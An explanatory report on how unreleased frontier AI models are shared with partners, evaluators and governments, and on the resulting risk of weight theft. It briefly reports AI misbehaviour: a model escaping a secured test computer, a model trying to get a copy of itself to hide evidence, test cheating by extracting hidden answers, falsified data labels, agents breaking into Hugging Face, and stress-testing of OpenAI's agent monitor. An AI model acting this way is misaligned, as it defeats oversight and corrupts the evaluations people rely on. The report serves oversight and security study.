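# Weight exposure when unreleased AI models are shared with partners, testers and evaluators

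## What is shared before launch, and what counts as exposing the weights?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually one that works with language, at the leading edge of what such systems can do. Before releasing a new one to everyone, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually let a few outsiders use it: businesses that want to build on it, government bodies that test it for dangers, and independent groups that do similar testing. Weight exposure is the risk that an unauthorised person gets hold of the model itself during this process, rather than only using it or learning something about it.

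### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent what the model knows. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The finished weights are a set of files that fairly ordinary software uses to compute answers to questions. Anybody with the files, the software and enough computing hardware can therefore run the model without an account and without the developer knowing.

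A developer that keeps the weight files can control how its model is used. Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons and banned the accounts, according to CBS News. This control can also hinder legitimate users. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on Anthropic's advanced models blocked its reverse-engineering work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone may download, and no developer's guardrails blocked the work.

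A developer cannot recall stolen weights, because they are a file that the thief can copy perfectly and pass on. The developer has no connection to the machine that holds the file, and a court order reaches only people the court can find. A company can change a stolen password, but changing the weights means training a different model, and the stolen one would still work. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either, since anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away.

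NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the first stage of training a new model was delayed by more than a month while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property. The company disclosed the delay in its filing for a stock-market listing.

### Who gets in early

Given what a leak would cost, it may seem odd to let anybody in. The reasons differ by recipient.

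Early-access customers are businesses that use a model before general availability. They get a head start, and the developer gets feedback, revenue or useful work. Anthropic, for example, held its Mythos model back from wide release and used it with partners to find and fix security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Third-party evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test a model for dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour or weak safeguards. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Developers run such tests themselves, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert argue in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that pace and commercial pressure can leave them with blind spots. Their report was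 written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, and it does not cover government testers. The case for external testing before launch is that tests can produce false negatives, missing a dangerous ability the model has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that if outsiders can test a model only after release, a bad launch decision may already be causing harm.

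Testers often ask for a reduced-safeguard version of a model, with refusals or filters removed, because they need to know whether a model that declines to help make a nerve agent is unable to help or only unwilling. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to offering such versions to independent evaluators where appropriate.

Governments have their own testers. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was renamed CAISSI in 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Both bodies depend on goodwill, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister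 says* describes the British agreements as voluntary. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

Contractors often stand between these recipients and the developer. Some write the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark with CAISSI and ran roughly 30 frontier models through it. Others supply the test environment, where a mistake can undo the developer's precautions. According to Anthropic's filing, an error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet despite instructions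 to the contrary, and models got into real computer systems. The models' activity escaped the test environment, but NDTV's account mentions no copied weights. Still, every contractor adds machines and staff that the developer does not manage.

### Where the model runs

The risk to the weights depends mostly on whose machines hold them. There are three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | Who could copy the weights | Can the developer switch access off? |
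|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | Its own staff with sufficient rights, or an intruder in its systems | Yes, by cancelling the key or closing the endpoint |
| Cloud-partner hosting | A cloud company, with the developer running some or all of the software | The same people, and possibly cloud staff or an intruder in the cloud company's systems | Yes for the customer; removal of the file may need the cloud company's cooperation |
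| Delivered weights | The recipient | Anyone with sufficient rights on the recipient's machines, or an intruder there | Not reliably; the developer can demand deletion but has trouble checking it |

In hosted access, the outsider gets an endpoint (a network address for sending requests to the model) and a key that identifies the account. The model runs on the developer's machines, which send back only its answers. The weights never reach the outsider's computers, so stealing those computers would not give a thief the model.

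Developers also share unreleased models by letting evaluators work on their premises. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other AI research groups, Transluce and Goodfire, and set out protocols that include a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors model checkpoints and source code. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further term for Apollo, under which OpenAI also supplies the tools and computing power. Most likely, the evaluators use the checkpoints at OpenAI and don't take copies away.

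Cloud-partner hosting is harder to classify, because the weights sit in another company's data centre but the customer still sees only an endpoint. Much ordinary hosted access may work this way, since developers rent a great deal of their computing power. For example, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon's AWS, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers. The list doesn't show whether a cloud administrator could copy the weights. That depends on who holds the encryption keys, who can log in to the machines, and whether the hardware shields the model's memory from the cloud provider. There is little public information on these points, and even less for unreleased models.

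Delivering the weights is the clearest case of exposure. The developer places a copy on machines that the recipient controls, and the protection of that copy then depends on the recipient's security. The developer can write deletion dates and audits into a contract, but it cannot disable the copy unless it builds in a way to do so, and that mechanism would have to work on the recipient's machines.

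### What can be lost

Reports of AI "leaks" group together events with very different consequences. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, credential compromise and accidental exposure. These categories mix what an attacker obtains with how the attacker got in. Asking what an unauthorized person now has is a simpler way to judge what has happened to the weights.

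In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of the weights of its LLaMA model. The full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and anyone who downloaded it could keep it, whatever Meta later decided.

**Use of the model.** If an employee of an early-access customer passes a login to a friend, the friend can put questions to an unreleased model and may do harm with the answers, but the weights have not moved and the access ends when the developer cancels the login. Theft of this kind of access is routine elsewhere in computing. In August 2025, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, the business-software service. A stolen evaluator's key would give access to an unreleased model in much the same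 way.

**Information about the model.** A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder publicly accessible that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. A reader of that folder would learn something about how Anthropic makes its models but could not run any of them. Developers guard this kind of knowledge separately from the model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property, even from evaluators it has invited into the building.

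Distillation does not fit neatly into these categories. It means training a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Hurel and colleagues classify it as model theft because the attacker ends up with a working imitation. Their example is OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have queried OpenAI's models on a large scale for this purpose. The original weights stay with the developer, and the imitator trains new ones, which may perform worse. A headline about a "stolen model" can therefore refer to either copied weights or distillation, but only copied weights count as weight exposure in the strict sense.

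No single ranking of these losses holds in every case. Only the theft of weights is inherently permanent, but a thief needs expensive hardware to run a large model. Someone with a stolen key to a version with reduced safeguards needs only an internet connection, and could do serious damage in the days before anyone notices. One loss can also lead to another, since an intruder may be able to use a stolen login to reach the machines that hold the weights.

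### How far inside an outsider can see

Evaluators and developers describe access by depth, in three grades.

With black-box access, an outsider sends requests to a model and reads its outputs. Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme in which a black-box tester may also read the model's written reasoning, query checkpoints from various stages of training, and switch off the safety filters.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The tester might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Letting testers fine-tune the model on their own data also counts as grey-box access.

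A tester with white-box access can read and change the model's activations and see its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. The tester can also retrain the model towards a goal of their choosing.

The two 2026 reports differ on whether white-box access includes the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues include them. The white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues list do not include possession of the weights file, and they note that a developer can provide this depth of access through on-site work or an interface that keeps the parameters on its own servers. So a statement that an evaluator had white-box access does not establish whether the evaluator received a copy of the weights. A customer could also have a copy without white-box access, if the weights were on a sealed machine in its own building and it could see only the model's answers.

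The distinction partly answers an old objection to deep testing, that it risks the theft it is meant to study. In NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government review, one respondent argued that auditors must be able to simulate the access a thief of the weights would have, since otherwise nobody knows how bad a theft would be. Testers can have many of a thief's abilities on a machine that the developer controls. Some risk remains, because what a deep interface returns can help an attacker work out parts of the model.

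### Announcement and general availability

A developer announces a model when it tells the public that the model exists, and the model becomes generally available when ordinary customers can use it. These can happen on the same day or months apart. By June 2026, for example, the press was writing about Mythos by name while only Anthropic's partners could use it. The pre-release window runs from the first outside access to general availability, whether or not the developer announces the model in between. After an announcement, more people know there is something worth stealing, but the announcement itself does not move any files.

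Evaluators can have very little time with a model before launch. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week, whereas the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Longer windows can delay launch, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version the testers examined may differ from the one it launches.

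Some models may never move beyond limited access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing Axios, says that one approach under consideration is to confine the most advanced systems to enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full capabilities to the public. Early-access customers would then be the only customers, and security arrangements meant for a few weeks of testing would have to last as long as the model stayed in use.

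## How do businesses and independent evaluators get unreleased models?

Project Glasswing, the programme through which partners use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to fix security holes, is better documented publicly than most early-access arrangements. It dates from April 2026, when Anthropic limited the model to partners because its abilities had improved so sharply, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws.

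### Who used Mythos Preview, and how

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, put the total at 40 companies, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put it at roughly 50.

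Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April. Anthropic had also shared earlier, less polished versions with some external pilot users, according to *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. One earlier version that Anthropic was running internally broke out of a secured test computer after a simulated user asked it to try, then did things Anthropic found more worrying. Outsiders can therefore have logins to a model while its developer is still discovering how it misbehaves.

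Glasswing partners reach Mythos through an endpoint, using either Anthropic's own interface or Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which sell access to many companies' models. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they send and $125 per million they receive. This pricing suits a service that counts traffic at the endpoint, and Anthropic's announcements mention no partner receiving weights. Partners do have to send their own material to the machines where Mythos runs, such as the code a bank wants it to check.

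Anthropic's announcements gave the number of organisations but not the number of people. David Lindner, security chief at the software-security company Contrast Security, estimated from outside that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez he thought this made a leak nearly inevitable. Two thousand people would mean 40 at each of 50 organisations, which is plausible for Microsoft but less so for a small team of open-source maintainers. Each extra user has a login that they could lose or lend. An unauthorised group did get into Mythos Preview, reportedly on the day of the announcement, but it gained only use of the model.

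In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them. Samsung and NATO were among the organisations added, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026). At the 40 people per organisation that Lindner implies, 200 organisations would have 8,000 users.

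Glasswing began as a research preview, but the arrangement is becoming permanent. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply to use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocking filters.

Keeping the weights in-house also makes it easier to withdraw a model. Anthropic has reported a US government export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer can carry out such an order by refusing requests at the endpoint, but that would not disable copies of the weights held by customers.

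### When a cloud company offers the model

Amazon and Google announced Mythos Preview on their platforms on the day Glasswing launched. AWS offers the model only in its Northern Virginia region and only to organisations on an initial allow-list, which its account staff contact directly (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Google offers it in private preview to a select group of Google Cloud customers (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Microsoft lists it in its catalogue among models from "Partners and Community" and gives priority to defensive security work (*Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, 2026).

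To a partner's engineers, a cloud company's endpoint looks much like Anthropic's own. Custody may be quite different, because there are two ways to offer another company's model:

- The cloud company runs the model on its own machines, so that a copy of the weights sits in its data centres.
- The cloud company checks the customer's login, forwards the request to the developer's machines and collects the payment. It never needs the weights.

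A customer cannot tell from the answers which of these is happening. Amazon and Google did not say in their announcements which method they used or how they protected any copy they held.

Amazon offered Mythos in only one region, which suggests that the model was running in Amazon's data centres in Virginia, since a service that only forwards requests has less reason to tie itself to one location. If so, a copy of the weights of a model that Anthropic considered too risky to sell openly was already on another company's premises. It may stay there until at least April 2027, the earliest end-of-life date that AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives for the model on Bedrock.

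If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all ran the model themselves, four companies, including its developer, would have held copies, while some 200 organisations could only send requests. Each of the three cloud companies would have been a host as well as a Glasswing partner. A Microsoft security engineer using Mythos to look for flaws in Windows needs only an endpoint, as an engineer at a bank does. The people who run Microsoft's data centres might have much greater access. How well each company separates the two groups is not public.

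Cloud hosting before launch may add less risk than it appears to, because Anthropic already buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and may have had to trust them with its weights anyway. The added risk comes from each additional set of machines that holds a copy and from the staff who maintain them.

Some of Anthropic's business customers have a zero-data-retention arrangement, which means that their requests and the model's answers are not kept. Anthropic changed the rules for these customers for Mythos-class models, including those who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although it told some of them that they could keep the arrangement for its Fable model. Anthropic could set these terms with either way of hosting, so the change doesn't show where the weights are.

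### OpenAI's staged releases

OpenAI gave businesses early access to GPT-6 Astra for the same reason as in Glasswing, but their head start was days instead of months. They went first so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to offer the model through AWS as well.

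Astra's customers almost certainly got an endpoint too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated monitoring of every external session in which the model uses tools, for example to run code or browse. OpenAI could not rely on this monitoring if the model ran on a customer's private server, because the customer could turn it off. Once AWS offers the model, the monitor has to run there too or receive the traffic from there.

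OpenAI also says it encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened the controls on who could use them and paused internal work that did not comply. It introduced these measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The system card gives few details of how the encryption works.

According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the first preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's previous model family, went only to a limited number of organisations that the US government had approved, and it included versions with relaxed safeguards.

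### What METR, Apollo Research and Irregular received

Independent evaluators use a model less than a large company scanning all its software does, but they usually ask for more unusual kinds of access. In one of the better-described cases, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to its hosted models. METR also had a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. All this counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

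OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex software for tests, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, benchmark scores, and reports of incidents inside the company. In some of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

The extra information mattered in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, so it relied partly on the scores OpenAI had shared to judge that the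 model was not far ahead of its rivals.

In return, METR accepted a non-disclosure agreement and a requirement that OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve its write-up. METR says the informal understanding was that these teams would check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies have provided access and tokens.

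Apollo Research had much less time with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo tested the model for three days, and for two of them it had enough capacity to run many tests at once on a near-final checkpoint with visible chain of thought. This allowed Apollo to run thousands of trials. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

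Apollo also measured how often Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, which happened in 41% of samples at one setting. Apollo could not compare that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5, for which the rate was 28%. The developer's choices about access limited what anyone could learn from the results. Because Astra noticed the tests so often and there had been so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

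Apollo was most likely using an endpoint, since it needed capacity to run so many trials and OpenAI was granting that capacity. Neither the three days nor the high-throughput access proves this.

Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, gives the least information of the three about its access. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it thanks OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it was able to do, but does not state how it reached the model, which version it had or how long the work took. Its demanding tests used real software and devices with no planted flaws, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

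This kind of work does not require the weights. The evaluator runs a program, often called a harness, on its own machines alongside the software under attack. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and sends back the result. This can go on for hours while the model stays in the developer's data centre. The evaluator still ends up with sensitive information. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in an up-to-date mobile device, and Irregular withheld the technical details while it reported the flaws to the companies concerned.

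### How long the tests last

Developers and evaluators publish the length of some tests. Most rows below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published figures compiled by the newsletter writer miclchen. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The Astra row is from OpenAI's system card, and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 row is from Charnock and colleagues.

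| Model and launch | Evaluator | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
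| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Half of these tests lasted a week or less. The longest was METR's test of GPT-5. METR had access four weeks before release, which would just reach the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice if the access lasted until launch. The tests have not steadily grown longer, and the newest in the table is the shortest. Developers don't publish the length of many tests, though, so these ten may not be typical.

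Individual testers have sometimes had access for longer. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4o started in early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, and worked on several versions as training continued. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and, unusually, specified that they had black-box access through an API.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun those that fail. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports this. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. According to miclchen, who quotes Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment.

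Short tests are bad for safety research, but they limit how long a key stolen from an evaluator is useful. A stolen key to Astra would have worked for at most three days if OpenAI cancelled it when the test ended.

### Has any evaluator received closed weights?

No published account of work by METR, Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio describes a developer giving them the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports from developers and evaluators to determine current practice, and say evaluators are often restricted to black-box access. They discuss deeper access mostly as something developers could offer.

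A developer could still have delivered weights privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A contract that included weights would probably be among the most confidential.

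Still, such deliveries are probably rare, if they happen at all. An evaluator would need enough specialised hardware to run a frontier model and strong enough security to protect a file that many governments would like to have. Setting that up would take far longer than most of the tests in the table. Developers can also already offer raw reasoning, early checkpoints and versions without safeguards through an endpoint.

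Evaluators sometimes work on models whose weights they could hold. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. DeepSeek had published the weights of both models, so METR didn't need permission and there were no secret weights to protect.

Developers of closed models have recently given evaluators more access to the companies themselves. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Apollo has gone further by placing six staff inside OpenAI. An evaluator who learns where a company's monitoring fails could do real damage by leaking that information, even without access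 to the weights.

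## What do government testers receive, and on whose machines does it run?

Governments have a better reason than most outsiders to want a copy of the weights, because some of their test questions are secret and an agency may not want to send them to a company's servers. They also have better means of guarding a copy. But no public document establishes where the models that American and British officials test run, so the evidence is indirect.

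### The American agreements

The US testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to match the AI Action Plan, a White House policy document that gives it the lead on testing models for national security risks. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With these, every major American frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

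NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of what the testers receive. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

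NIST's count of 40 evaluations may include released models, because the agreements also cover assessment after release and NIST gave only the total. The count is also hard to compare with UK AISI's 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements as voluntary, non-contractual commitments that a company can leave at any time, and CAISI has no power to block a release. If the government held a copy of the weights, a company that left would have to ask for the copy to be returned or deleted, and the public cannot know whether the agreements provide for that.

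The testing body has also stopped publishing its research and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. In August, Congress began asking why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

### What classified testing could mean

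NIST also said that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording establishes only that the agreements allow such tests, not whether any have taken place.

A classified environment is a set of computers, networks and rooms that a government has approved for secret material and keeps apart from the internet. Testers may need one because the test itself can contain secrets. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is right, an examiner has to know the right answer, and even a well-chosen question may give something away. There are three obvious ways to put such a question to a model:

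- A guarded link to the developer's servers. The tester works on the closed network, and a gateway checks each message before passing it to the developer's endpoint and bringing back the answer. The weights stay where they were. The question, though, leaves the closed network, so the tester can send only unclassified questions unless the developer has servers and staff approved for secrets.
- A government cloud. Some cloud companies run separate data centres for secret government work. Installing the model in one would be a form of cloud-partner hosting, with a new copy of the weights in the care of security-cleared staff. The developer's own engineers might not have the clearance to look after it.
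- A copy on the agency's closed network. No question leaves the building. This is delivery of the weights, although the developer could ask for protections such as encryption tied to the agency's hardware.

The phrase could also mean only that testers send unclassified questions to an ordinary endpoint and take the answers into a secure room, where specialists compare them with what the government knows.

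The public record confirms none of these arrangements. CAISI has an incentive to use a government cloud for secret questions, since its small budget can't pay for much specialised hardware and the staff to run it. But other agencies, some with far larger computing budgets, may take part in the tests. CAISI could also be using different methods for different tests.

Putting a copy of the weights on a closed government network gives access to a second group of people, whom the developer did not hire and cannot monitor. The copy is not necessarily easier to steal than the original, because an intruder on the internet would have trouble reaching it and government security may be better than the developer's. If the copy had its safeguards removed for testing, a thief would not need to train the refusals away.

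### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up another route for government access. The order gave three bodies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers: the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

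A classified benchmark first measures how good models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

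The text of the order places the 30 days before the release to partners, though some accounts, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), place them before public release. The order's timing can make the pre-release window much longer. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, notes that a wider release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay to the open market can be long. Mythos Preview, for example, spent months in its partner phase.

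The order never mentions weights. It provides for government "access" to covered models, which could mean a login or a copy of the files. That access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. These are weak evidence that the government receives copies. A developer would want most of them for a hosted model too, because an official can share a login or talk about what the model did. The classified benchmark is slightly better evidence, because if the questions are secret, the model has to run on machines approved to receive them. But perhaps only the pass mark and the results are secret, in which case the questions could go to an ordinary endpoint.

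Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day the White House was to brief companies on it. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which also cited a Politico report that the reviews would cover only American developers' top models.

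Developers outside the briefings therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they hadn't read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right had called for publication. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and its standards confidential. Nobody has to publish the results or say which companies took part, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

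There was no sign by early December that the White House had published it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met AI companies on 3 December to discuss a different document, the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. They set dates for hiring outside auditors and starting internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes controls meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems. The published summaries of the accord do not mention theft of the models themselves.

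### The NSA and the trusted partners

The NSA is the American agency most likely to want its own copy of a model. In August 2026 its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). "All" could mean every covered model or something broader, and "access" could again mean a login rather than a copy.

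The agency had gone beyond testing. In May The Next Web reported that the agency was using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An analyst who uses a model to look for weaknesses in a foreign network reveals the target to whoever runs the model with every request. That is a good reason to keep the model on a closed network. Testers have less reason to do so, because they can often invent a harmless stand-in for the real target.

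Anthropic would have a reason to resist handing over the weights. Its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic could watch for such uses at its own endpoint and block them, but if the NSA had the weights, Anthropic would have to rely on the agency's assurances. Neither side has said how the NSA accesses Mythos.

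The government began controlling who else gets access before the framework existed. The export control directive issued in June barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions.

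The trusted partner programme gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and that there is confusion over how the programme works. The executive order separately asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations need the help because their own security is often poor, but that also makes it risky to give them logins to a powerful hacking tool.

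### Britain loses access and regains it

Under its voluntary agreements with developers, UK AISI had tested every earlier Anthropic model that the company put through outside pre-release evaluation. Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, was the first exception, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A week earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

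AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, disclosed the US-only restriction in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic did not explain the restriction further, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Financial Times reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

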